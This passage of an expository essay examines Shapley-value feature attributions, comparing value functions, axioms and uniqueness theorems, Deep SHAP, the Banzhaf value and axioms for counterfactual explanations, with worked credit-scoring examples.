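| The calculation uses only realistic inputs | no | no | yes |

### The diabetes case study

To check whether unused features get credit on real data, Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict disease progression from ten features. The fitted model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven features had no effect on its output, yet they all got non-zero attributions under the conditional choice and zero under the baseline choice.

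Some of that credit may come from a shortage of data rather than from real correlation. The team estimated each conditional average from patients who shared the known values. If only one patient in the data has a particular blood pressure, the "average" is that patient's own prediction. If all ten of a patient's values are unique, whichever feature comes first gets the entire difference, so averaging over all orders gives the ten features equal attributions. Adding a little noise to the data makes this happen for every patient, and body mass index and sex then get identical attributions. The team also tried treating values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations as equal, but the attributions changed with the width, and the team had no clear way to choose it.

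Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) isolate this problem with simulated data in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. Their model is $10x_1 - 10x_2$, and a third feature is unused and independent of the others, so its correct conditional attribution is zero. They explain the model's output for an input whose third feature has an extreme value. One standard way of estimating the conditional averages needed more than 10,000 data points to bring that feature's attribution close to zero. Another, which trains a second model to predict the first one's output from incomplete inputs, still gave the unused feature a larger attribution than the average for the other two with 100,000 points.

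So the diabetes study is good evidence about a common way of estimating conditional attributions, but weaker evidence about how much credit the seven features would get under the true distribution.

### Faithful to the model or to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal choice on causal grounds. They distinguish an applicant's real savings from the number that somebody types into the savings field. The typed numbers cause the program's output, whatever causes what in the applicant's life. To find the effect of some of these numbers, we set them by hand and let the others vary as usual. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that we set rather than observe,

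$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S;\, X_{\bar S})],$$

which is exactly the marginal value function. The argument requires no knowledge of causes outside the computer.

Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper defined SHAP values by the conditional choice, but its KernelSHAP algorithm approximates them by assuming that features are independent, and therefore computes marginal values. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal choice should have been the definition, and they warned other researchers against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

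Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including Lundberg and Lee, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose. They recommend the marginal choice for understanding how a particular model behaves, and the conditional choice for using a model to learn about the world. For linear models with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the marginal attribution is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, while the conditional attribution spreads credit among correlated features. Take $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, with normally distributed features that have mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$ and $x_1$ is independent, the conditional attributions are $1$, $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, and the last two both approach 2.5 as $\rho$ approaches 1.

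In the first of their two main experiments, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending platform LendingClub to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution, set up to ten of them to their average values in that order, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average lowers the log-odds of a logistic regression by exactly $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the quantity that the marginal attribution measures. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature while everything correlated with it stays the same.

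The second experiment is more informative because it compares the attributions with a known answer that doesn't depend on the model. The team used real gene-expression data from leukemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attributions, because a dropped gene could still receive a nonzero conditional attribution. Chen and colleagues conclude that giving zero to features the model ignores is undesirable when the goal is to find the genes that affect the response.

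However, they got about the same result with marginal attributions by fitting an elastic net, a regression that keeps correlated genes together. That took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional attributions took six hours. A biologist who wants to spread credit among correlated genes can therefore change the model instead of the value function.

People also disagree about what credit for an unused feature means. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it got credit under the conditional choice, although it wasn't an input to the model. They think this could help detect bias, because a model may depend on a sensitive feature through others that correlate with it. Sundararajan and Najmi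 consider the same behavior a danger in fairness audits, because an auditor may conclude that the model uses a feature that it doesn't. Both readings are possible because the credit depends on the model's behavior and on correlations in the data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find features that correlate with a sensitive one.

Researchers have not settled on one choice since. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal choice as dominant in recent work and in the most common software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), published the same month, describes the conditional choice as standard. Seven months later, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) called the question "not a settled matter" and noted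 that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, use the marginal choice by default. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "SHAP values" which quantity a report is giving them.

### The cost of unrealistic inputs

The marginal and baseline choices give zero to unused features, but they do so by combining values that may never occur together. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the first two are 2 and 3, the third must be 6. The marginal choice keeps the 2 and the 3 and draws the third value from other cases, so it may evaluate the model at $(2, 3, -1)$. The model was not trained on such inputs, but its outputs for them still affect the explanation.

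Someone who wants to hide a model's behavior can exploit KernelSHAP's use of unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the ones KernelSHAP generates. The resulting explanations make the models look fair.

Yeh and colleagues tested whether the conditional choice prevents such attacks, and found it more robust than the baseline and marginal choices but still vulnerable. They trained a network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, after adding a bias that depended on sex. They then retrained it to reverse the effect of sex on unrealistic inputs only, and its predictions stayed the same for over 99% of the test cases. Under the baseline and marginal choices, the attribution to sex became negative. Under two versions of the conditional choice, it fell by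 more than half. For one of those versions, they also had to alter the second model, which predicts outputs from incomplete inputs, so an attacker would need access to both models.

### Can axioms settle the choice?

One way to address the problem that the axioms concern the game is to state axioms about the model instead. Sundararajan and Najmi did this for the baseline choice, whose Shapley values they call Baseline Shapley. Their uniqueness theorem uses linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and *demand monotonicity*, which conditional attributions violated in the example with $100x + y$. The theorem also needs completeness, which they treat as part of the problem definition. Without it, a method that always returns zero would satisfy all the axioms.

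The proof relies on the faulty reduction to cost-sharing from the previous section, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* repairs by adding non-decreasing positivity. Even with this repair, the theorem takes the baseline as given. Sundararajan and Najmi see the choice of baseline as useful flexibility. For example, a bank could give the baseline the same age as the applicant, so that the explanation credits only features the applicant can change. They concede that sometimes no baseline is compelling and suggest averaging over several. Such an average also satisfies dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity, so these axioms don't determine which baselines to include.

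Yeh and colleagues go a step further and state axioms for the value function itself. They want it to respect both the model and the probability $p$ of each input (strictly, a density if the features are continuous). Their robustness axiom limits how far the value of a coalition can move when the model changes only on improbable inputs. Together with versions of linearity, symmetry, dummy and completeness that apply to the model and the probabilities jointly, and two more technical axioms, it leaves a single value function:

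$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S;\, x'_{\bar S}).$$

The resulting attributions are called Joint Baseline Shapley. In the census test, the attribution to sex fell only slightly after the attack. The theorem needs the completeness axiom, contrary to the paper's remark, because doubling the value of every coalition would satisfy all the other axioms.

The drawback is that these attributions explain the model's output multiplied by the probability of the input. Suppose the bank gives every applicant a score of 50. With the population from the first table, an applicant with only a job has the value $50 \times 0.1 = 5$, and the baseline applicant with neither a job nor savings has the value $50 \times 0.4 = 20$. The job's attribution is $5 - 20 = -15$, even though the score doesn't depend on it, only because applicants with a job and no savings are rarer than those with neither.

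Yeh and colleagues found signs of the same shift on photographs. As they deleted the pixels with the highest attributions, they measured the average of two quantities, where lower is better. Joint Baseline Shapley did better than Baseline Shapley on output times probability (0.207 against 0.27) but worse on the output alone (0.549 against 0.504).

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, use axioms to describe the possible rules for removing features instead of selecting one. They show that any such rule splits a model into a sum of pieces, one for each set of features. For the applicant with a job and savings, the baseline choice gives the familiar pieces of 10, 20 and 20. The marginal choice splits the score into 23 for no features, 7 for the job, 12 for the savings and 8 for the pair. Dividing each piece equally among its features,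 as in Shapley's proof, gives the job $7 + 4 = 11$.

Gevaert and Saeys then state functional axioms, which concern the model rather than the game, and prove which conditions on the pieces guarantee them. This lets users check in advance whether a method will have a property they care about. Users still have to choose which behavior of the model to explain, how to remove features and how to combine the pieces. Gevaert and Saeys regard selecting a method objectively as an open problem.

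*Beyond Shapley Values* presents a more hopeful view of theoretical criteria for value functions. It cites recent work that replaces conditional averages with another kind of projection that explicitly accounts for dependence between features. Using this projection again requires choosing which decomposition of the model one wants.

These results can't settle the choice of value function, because accepting one of their axioms already amounts to making that choice. The model-level dummy axiom excludes the conditional choice, but Chen and colleagues reject that axiom for biological discovery. The robustness axiom excludes the baseline choice, but a bank that wants to know what its program does with a rare applicant has no reason to discount rare inputs. The theorems are useful because they show which requirement leads to which value function. Premise 4 then depends on whether the requirement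 suits the user's question.

### Deep SHAP: one model, several games

The guarantee can also fail after users have chosen a value function, if their software applies the theorem to parts of the model. This is why Deep SHAP assigned ¼, ¼ and ½ to the three features of a product (all at 1, with a baseline of 0) when the network computed $x_1x_2$ first.

The calculation starts at the output, with a game between two players, $x_3$ and the intermediate product $x_1x_2$. Neither has any value without the other, so each gets ½. A second game then divides the ½ for the intermediate product equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which get ¼ each. Both divisions are correct Shapley values and satisfy all the axioms, but we wanted to solve a single game with three players, which gives each of them ⅓.

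We can also see the error in the orders of arrival. The last feature to arrive always gets the entire output, because the product stays at 0 until then. Over all six orders, each feature comes last twice. Deep SHAP's result equals the average over only the four orders in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ arrive consecutively. In those four, $x_3$ comes last twice, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ once each. The attributions still add up to 1, so a user who checks only completeness won't notice the error. Computing Baseline Shapley for the whole network gives ⅓ to each feature, whichever two the network multiplies first.

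## Are the axioms properties a good explanation must have?

Premise 2 is that each axiom states a property every good explanation should have. The premise is false if a good explanation for even one legitimate purpose lacks one of these properties. A uniqueness proof doesn't help us decide whether the premise is true. For each axiom, we have to ask who would want the property it requires and which methods become available if we drop it.

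### Completeness

Some questions are about how to divide a total. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, describe a firm that buys a foreign good, so its spending equals the amount times the unit price times the exchange rate. In one quarter the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, which raises spending from 4 to 90. The manufacturing department determines the amount and the procurement department negotiates the price. To assign blame, the firm might multiply the change in each factor by the slope of spending with respect to that factor at the final values. That gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate, which add up to 130.5, although spending rose by only 86. The Shapley value, with the earlier quarter as the baseline, gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to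 86.

Completeness also gives attributions a scale. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out, the size of an attribution then shows how much of the change in output a feature accounts for, and its sign shows the direction.

But when features interact, there may be no natural way to divide the total. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) asks why importance should be additive in that case. The paper is about a feature's importance to a statistical model as a whole, but the question also applies to single outputs. In the credit example, $10a + 20b + 20ab$, removing the job lowers the score by 30 points and removing the savings lowers it by 40. Both figures are correct, although they add up to more than the score. The Shapley value assigns 10 points of the bonus to the job, but nothing in the model corresponds to those 10 points.

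Without completeness, one candidate is the *Banzhaf value*, which comes from the study of voting power. It averages a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other features, with equal weight for each coalition:

$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

This is the average effect of adding the feature when a coin toss decides whether each of the others is present. With two features it equals the Shapley value, so the credit example still gives 20 and 30. The two methods differ for the product $abc$, with all three features at 1 and a baseline of 0. Feature $a$ can be added to four coalitions, but it raises the output by 1 only when added to the pair of $b$ and $c$. Each feature therefore gets ¼, for a total of ¾, while the Shapley value gives each ⅓, for a total of 1. The total can also be too large. If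 the output is 1 when at least two of the three features are present, each feature raises the output by 1 in two of the four coalitions and gets ½, for a total of 1½.

The Banzhaf value satisfies dummy, symmetry and linearity, and it has a useful property that the Shapley value lacks. If an analyst merges two features into one, the merged feature gets exactly the sum of their separate attributions. For $abc$, the Banzhaf value gives $b$ and $c$ ¼ each, and merging them produces a feature with ½. The Shapley value gives them ⅓ each, but the merged feature gets ½ instead of ⅔.

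If we replace completeness with this property and require completeness only for models with a single feature, the Banzhaf value is the only method left. Suppose a model gives a bonus of 1 only when $k$ features are all present. Symmetry gives these features equal shares, and each merger doubles the share, until one feature remains and gets the whole bonus. The original shares must therefore be $1/2^{k-1}$, and linearity extends the result to all other models. So premise 3 also holds for the Banzhaf value.

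Weber, in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, objects that the Banzhaf value attributes incompatible beliefs to the players. In a three-player game, each player would expect to join last with probability ¼, but somebody has to be last, so the three probabilities should add up to 1. Weber finds that this leads to sudden jumps in measured power in some voting games with a few large voters and many tiny ones. The objection is strong for people about to form a coalition but much weaker for features, because an analyst who reports a feature's average effect makes no prediction about the order in which features arrive.

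A firm that is apportioning blame therefore needs completeness, but someone who wants to know what happens when a feature changes does not.

### Linearity

Sun and Sundararajan offer two arguments for additivity. First, if a system consists of independent processes whose results add up, we should be able to attribute each one separately and add the results. Second, since an attribution amounts to replacing the function with a linear one, it should at least preserve any linear structure the function already has. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, is a practical case where adding models makes sense.

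Game theorists questioned Shapley's additivity axiom within a few years of his paper, and Kumar and colleagues quote the remark that it is "not nearly so innocent as the other two." They worried that players in a combined game can do things they couldn't do in either game alone. Suppose players 2 and 3 can earn 1 together in one game, and players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together in another. Additivity gives player 2 half of each, for a total of 1, and the other two ½ each. But if the games are played together, players 1 and 3 can jointly refuse to work with player 2, who then earns nothing, so equal shares of ⅔ might be fairer.

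This objection doesn't apply to models, because features don't bargain. Kumar and colleagues raise a different one. They first consider a non-additive rule that gives dummies zero and divides the total equally among the other features. For the model $10a + 20b$, it gives each feature 15, which hides that savings count twice as much as a job. They concede that additivity seems necessary for attributions to be meaningful for additive models. But they argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative about models that multiply features. If the features are independent and have an average of zero, the product $x_1x_2$ at $(100, 0.1)$ is 10, and each feature gets 5, even though raising $x_1$ by 1 adds 0.1 to the output and raising $x_2$ by 1 adds 100.

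That is a fair warning against reading Shapley values as a guide to which change would matter most, but it isn't an objection to linearity. Knowing only one of the two features leaves the expected product at zero, so the features are interchangeable in the game, and completeness and symmetry alone force an equal split.

A better test of linearity is a model that nobody would naturally describe as a sum. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have a job ($a$), and also those who have both savings ($b$) and a guarantor ($c$). The rule can be written as $a + bc - abc$, where the last term avoids double-counting applicants who qualify both ways. For an applicant with all three, linearity gives the job $1 - ⅓ = ⅔$ and each of the others $½ - ⅓ = ⅙$. Completeness and symmetry alone would allow any division that treats savings and guarantor equally, such as ⅓ each. Linearity selects the first division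 by treating $-abc$ as a separate model, in which having all three counts against the applicant. The bank has no such model, and it's hard to see why our views about it should determine how we explain the real one.

The usual reply is that Young's theorem derives the Shapley value from completeness, symmetry and strong monotonicity, without linearity. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, notes that the proof needs only one consequence of strong monotonicity: a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games must receive the same value in both. Dummy and linearity together also imply this condition, because such a player is a dummy in the difference between the games. Young calls the condition "much weaker" than those two axioms combined and only slightly stronger than dummy.

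Strong monotonicity is certainly easier to explain to a layperson than a weighted sum of models. But applying it to the bank's rule takes us through equally artificial models:

1. Start with a model that subtracts 1 if all three features are present. Symmetry and completeness give each feature −⅓.
2. Add 1 when savings and a guarantor are both present. The job's marginal contributions stay the same, so it keeps −⅓. The total is now 0, so the other two get ⅙ each.
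3. Add 1 for a job. The contributions of savings and guarantor stay the same, so they keep ⅙ each, and the job gets the remaining ⅔.

Someone who thinks ⅔ is the wrong answer for the job therefore can't accept all of Young's axioms. Young's theorem shows that dropping linearity is not enough to avoid the Shapley value, but it doesn't make the Shapley value more plausible in the cases that made linearity doubtful.

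A layperson would also understand strong monotonicity as a statement about the model, whereas the theorem guarantees it only for the game. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that the property can hold for the game but fail for the model, even with independent features. For example, suppose a single feature is 0 or 2 with equal probability in the data, and is 1 in the case being explained. If the model returns 0, 1 and 1 for the values 0, 1 and 2, the attribution is $1 - ½ = ½$. A model that returns 0, 1 and 2 is at least as steep everywhere, but its attribution is lower, at $1 - 1 = 0$.

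Other replacements for additivity are harder to apply to features. Basteck and Huettner (2023) derive the Shapley value from completeness, symmetry, dummy and two conditions that protect the rule from manipulation. No coalition may gain by shifting worth among its own subgroups, and none may gain from being worth less. Resistance to manipulation is a good reason to use the Shapley value when the players are people who could misreport what they earn, but a feature such as a pixel cannot misreport anything.

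### Symmetry

Symmetry seems to require impartiality between features. Sun and Sundararajan explain their version, anonymity, as the idea that an attribution should treat all variables equally apart from their initial and final values. We may not always want this impartiality when features play different roles outside the model.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) examines what the symmetry axiom requires under the conditional value function. Two features are then interchangeable if they carry the same information about the model's output, whatever else we know. Usually this means each determines the other. If one also causes the other, we may want to give the cause all the credit, but the axiom requires an equal split.

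Their alternative keeps the average over orders of arrival but lets the analyst choose the weights. A *distal* explanation counts only the orders in which known causes come before their effects, so it favours root causes. A *proximate* explanation counts only the reverse orders and so favours immediate causes. If the analyst knows nothing about causes, all orders count equally and the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

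In the credit example, suppose that having a job causes people to save. A distal explanation then uses only the order "job, then savings". Under the baseline choice, it gives 10 to the job and 40 to the savings, so the cause gets less than its Shapley value of 20. Under the conditional choice, which Frye and colleagues use, the cause gets more than its Shapley value. In the population from the previous section, learning that an applicant has a job raises the expected score from 23 to 42, partly because most people with jobs have savings. The job therefore gets 19 and the savings get 8, compared with Shapley values of 12.5 and 14.5. A proximate explanation under the conditional choice gives 6 to the job and 21 to the savings.

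Frye and colleagues tested the idea on census data with a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, and averaged the attributions over the data to measure how much of the model's accuracy each feature accounts for. Sex had a relatively small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. The model was right 85% of the time, and 76% of people belonged to the larger class, so there was little accuracy to attribute. The asymmetric value for sex is larger because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and it gets credit for that information when it comes before them.

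Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The small value is what sex adds on average when other features may already be known, and the large value is what it adds before any of its effects are known. The large value may well be more useful to someone studying how inequality reaches a model's predictions, but the symmetry axiom rules it out.

Asymmetric values also depend on how much causal knowledge the analyst supplies, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation. In *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, the user must specify a partial causal order. For causal Shapley values, a related method, the user must also specify which groups of features share a hidden cause. The software can't check these claims against the model.

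Frye and colleagues also state that weighted averages over orders are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy. This is false as stated, for much the same reason as the original theorem for integrated gradients. One counterexample is the rule that doubles the credit from the order "job, then savings" and subtracts the credit from the opposite order. In the baseline version of the credit example, the job gets $2 \times 10 - 30 = -10$ and the savings get $2 \times 40 - 20 = 60$. The rule satisfies all three axioms, but it gives a negative number to a job that never lowers the score, which no average over orders could do. The uniqueness result needs another axiom that rules out negative attributions when no feature ever lowers the value of a coalition.

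### Dummy

Hardly anyone defends giving credit to a feature that has no effect. If we drop the dummy axiom and keep the other three, we can mix the Shapley value with equal division. In the credit example with the useless third input $c$, an equal mixture of the two gives about 18.3 to the job, 23.3 to the savings and 8.3 to $c$. Among people, such a rule could express solidarity with members who are unable to contribute, but that reason doesn't apply to features.

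People disagree about which function, the model or the game, a feature has to leave unchanged to get no credit. The choice matters because, as the previous section showed, a feature can be a dummy in the model but not in the game. Kumar and colleagues trace one side of this debate to work by Adler and colleagues, who measure the information in a feature by how well the other features predict it. On that view, an auditor should be able to detect that a model relies on a proxy, as in redlining, where lenders used a neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Someone with this view rejects dummy as a requirement about the model but can still accept it as a requirement about the game.

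Dummy is also a weak guarantee. It applies only to features that never affect the model's output, while users usually want to know which features affected a particular output. Sun and Sundararajan therefore consider a stronger version, in which a feature also gets zero if it has no effect between its baseline value and its actual value. For example, a model might use age only for people over 65. If the applicant is 40 and the baseline age is 30, the stronger version requires age to get zero, but ordinary dummy does not.

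*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses another notion of relevance. It compares attribution with feature selection, which looks for a set of features that is the reason for a prediction and contains nothing redundant. The paper reports that a feature outside all such sets can get a higher Shapley value than a feature inside one.

Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature nonzero credit. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have a job or savings, and half of all applicants have each, independently. For an applicant with a job and no savings, the job guarantees approval, so it is a complete reason on its own and the lack of savings is irrelevant. Under the marginal choice, the approval rate is ¾ if we know nothing, 1 if we know about the job, and ½ if we know only that savings are missing. The Shapley values are therefore ⅜ for the job and −⅛ for the lack of savings.

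The −⅛ is misleading if we read the list as the reasons for approval, since the lack of savings made no difference once the applicant had a job. It is correct as a statement about chances, because applicants without savings are approved less often. "Refutation" is therefore too strong if it means that the values are wrong for every purpose. But the dummy axiom does not guarantee that an irrelevant feature gets zero, so users who expect this will be disappointed.

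### Implementation invariance

Implementation invariance requires two models with the same outputs on all inputs to get the same attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that the attributions could otherwise carry information about the implementation, such as the network's architecture. Someone refused a loan doesn't care whether the bank's software multiplied $x_1$ by $x_2$ before or after it used $x_3$. Deep SHAP's attributions depend on this order, which is a defect if the purpose is to explain the decision.

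For other purposes, we want an explanation of the internal steps. Suppose one network multiplies the job and savings inputs to compute the bonus, and another stores the four possible scores separately. Each applicant gets the same score from both networks. An engineer who wants to remove the bonus has to change different parts of the two networks, and further training may affect them differently. An explanation that must be identical for both cannot help the engineer tell them apart. So the axiom is reasonable for explanations of input-output behaviour but not for explanations of mechanism.

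But giving up the axiom does not by itself explain a network's mechanism. Deep SHAP gives ¼, ¼ and ½ when a network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, but an engineer who sees only those numbers can't infer the order, because the weighted sum $x_1/4 + x_2/4 + x_3/2$ gets the same attributions. A description of the mechanism would have to mention the intermediate product, which a list with one number per input can't include. This is a reason to use another kind of explanation for that purpose, rather than an attribution method that violates the axiom.

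### Proportionality or demand monotonicity

Even people who accept all the axioms so far have to choose between integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley (the Shapley value with missing features set to their baseline values). Both methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, implementation invariance and affine scale invariance, which makes attributions independent of units. Sundararajan and Najmi separate them with one further axiom each. Adding *proportionality*, which concerns models that depend only on the sum of their features, leads to integrated gradients. Adding *demand monotonicity* leads to Baseline Shapley: if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. (Both results need the non-decreasing positivity axiom that repaired the theorem for integrated gradients.)

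The two methods often agree. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) shows that they give the same attributions if the model is a sum of functions of single features and products of two features, as the credit score is. Sun and Sundararajan had already proved a uniqueness theorem for a wider class, which allows products of any number of different features. On that class, exactly one method satisfies dummy, additivity, anonymity, affine scale invariance and a ban on attributions with the wrong sign. They also prove that outside the class more than one method satisfies these axioms, and there the two methods can give different attributions.

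| Model | Input | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10x_1 + 20x_2 + 20x_1x_2$ | (1, 1) | 20 and 30 | 20 and 30 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ | (5, 1) | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | (4, 3) | 0 and 3 | 1½ and 1½ |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | (1, 1) | ⅔ and ⅓ | ½ and ½ |

All the baselines are zero. The cube's numbers come from the expansion $x_1^3 + 3x_1^2x_2 + 3x_1x_2^2 + x_2^3$, whose four terms at $(5, 1)$ are 125, 75, 15 and 1. Both methods give the first term to $x_1$ and the last to $x_2$. Baseline Shapley splits the two mixed terms equally, so $x_1$ gets $125 + 37.5 + 7.5 = 170$. Integrated gradients splits them by exponent, so $x_1$ gets two thirds of 75 and one third of 15, for a total of $125 + 50 + 5 = 180$, which is five times the 36 for $x_2$, as proportionality requires.

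Sundararajan and Najmi find the integrated gradients result "a bit more principled" here. Their view is convincing for pooled investments, but not when one feature is income and the other is age, because there is no reason to treat a year of age like a dollar of income.

Integrated gradients can violate demand monotonicity when a model outputs the minimum of its inputs. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of the amount the applicant's income supports and the amount the collateral covers. If these are 1 and 3, the loan is 1, and integrated gradients attributes all of it to income. If the applicant's income then rises enough to support 4, the loan rises to 3, but the attribution to income falls from 1 to 0 because collateral is now the smaller amount. An applicant who compares the two explanations could conclude that the raise hurt the application.

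Baseline Shapley avoids this by attributing ½ to income before the raise and 1½ after it. But it gives income and collateral equal credit in both cases, so the applicant can't learn from it which of them limits the loan, as they can from integrated gradients. Someone who wants a larger loan needs that information, while attributions that move in the right direction matter to someone who tracks explanations over time.

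The choice of value function affects this comparison too. Sundararajan and Najmi report Baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum at $(5, 1)$, and interpret them as $x_1$ raising the minimum and $x_2$ lowering it. But their formula, which sets a missing feature to zero, gives ½ each. The reported values are the Shapley values of a different game, which leaves a missing feature out of the minimum, so that $x_1$ alone is worth 5.

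The last row of the table concerns how we record a feature. Suppose a square plot of land costs its area times the price per square metre, and both equal 1. With area as the feature, both methods give ½ to each. If we record the plot's side length instead, its cost becomes $x_1^2x_2$, and integrated gradients gives ⅔ to the side and ⅓ to the price per square metre. Baseline Shapley still gives ½ each. Ward and colleagues point out that this holds for any nonlinear change of scale, such as replacing income with its logarithm. Affine scale invariance doesn't cover such changes because it applies only to changes of unit and zero point.

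However, Baseline Shapley has to evaluate the model on stranger inputs than integrated gradients does. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients uses darker versions of the photograph, while Baseline Shapley uses images that mix black pixels with original ones. Ward and colleagues varied the amount of missing data in experiments and found that Shapley attributions could be less consistent than those from the straight-line path of integrated gradients. They think this is because the Shapley paths go further from the training data. They recommend the straight line unless there is a more meaningful path, and they consider uniqueness claims irrelevant to most applications.

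Neither axiom is a property that every good explanation must have. Each describes something that some users want, and the two theorems imply that no method that satisfies the shared axioms can also satisfy both of these.

### Selecting features

People also use Shapley values to decide which features to keep in a model. For this purpose, the value of a coalition of features is usually the accuracy of a model that uses only those features. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), by Fryer and colleagues, uses toy games to argue that the axioms can work against this goal.

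A shared taxi shows how this can happen. Suppose three passengers who live along one road would pay fares of 3, 7 and 10 if they travelled alone, and a group that shares a taxi pays only the highest of its members' fares. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, which is a fair way to divide the bill. Now suppose the same numbers measure the predictive power of three features. The third feature achieves 10 by itself and the other two add nothing to it, so the best selection is the third feature alone. The Shapley values still give 40% of the credit to the two redundant features, because these values count what each feature would add to a model without the third.

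A firm choosing features will never use most of those models. *Feature Importance* similarly objects that it isn't clear why axioms for a statistical model should refer to all its submodels. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that Shapley values may give weight to variables irrelevant to the outcome, which makes Shapley values less useful for both scientific discovery and feature selection.

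Here, too, relaxing an axiom can help. If we drop symmetry and count only the orders in which the third feature comes first, that feature gets 10 and the others get 0. Frye and colleagues propose asymmetric values for this purpose. When a group of features always comes first, its credit can be used to estimate the accuracy achievable with that group alone, without retraining the model. The analyst still has to decide which groups to try.

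Methods designed for selection return a set of features instead of a list of numbers. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) finds that several of them satisfy counterparts of symmetry, dummy, and Young's condition that only marginal contributions matter. These methods seem to have no counterpart of completeness or additivity, and the remaining properties don't single out one method. Anyone choosing among them has to argue from how well they select features.

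## Axioms for other kinds of explanation, and axioms that conflict

Some explanations take a form other than a score for each feature. Someone refused a loan may want to know what would have led to approval, and an engineer may want to know how strongly two parts of a network interact. Researchers have written axioms for these explanations too. Some of the resulting theorems show that only one method satisfies a set of axioms, and others show that no method can satisfy every axiom in a set.

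### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation, such as "with an income of $35,000, you would have got the loan", describes a change that would alter a decision. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) states nine axioms for methods that produce such explanations. Its example is a program that decides where to take a friend, based on the weather and the friend's favourite activity.

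| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

An explanation is a set of feature values, and a method may return several explanations for a case or none. Some explanations consist of values to abandon ("if it had not been hot"), and others consist of values to introduce ("if it had been mild").

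| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | Explanations contain only values that the case has |
| Coreness | Explanations contain only values that all cases with this decision share |
| Sceptical Validity | Changing exactly the named values always changes the decision, whatever replaces them |
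| Novelty | Explanations contain only values that the case lacks |
| Weak Validity | Putting the named values into this case changes the decision |
| Strong Validity | No case with the named values gets the original decision |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of these axioms are impossible, including the combination of Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility. These four conflict when, for example, the program chooses the cinema both on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading and on a mild day for a friend who likes skiing, because the two cases have no value in common.

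1. By Success, the method returns at least one explanation for the freezing reader.
2. By Equivalence, it returns the same explanation for the mild-weather skier.
3. By Feasibility, this explanation contains only values that both cases have. There are none, so it is empty.
4. Non-Triviality forbids empty explanations, so no method satisfies all four axioms.

Any three of the four axioms are compatible, and what a method can show about the freezing reader depends on which one its designer drops.

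| Axiom given up | A method that satisfies the other three | Its answer for the freezing reader |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Name values that all cases with this decision share | none |
| Non-Triviality | Always return the empty explanation | an empty one |
| Equivalence | Name the values in this case that would have to change | "freezing", "reading", or both |
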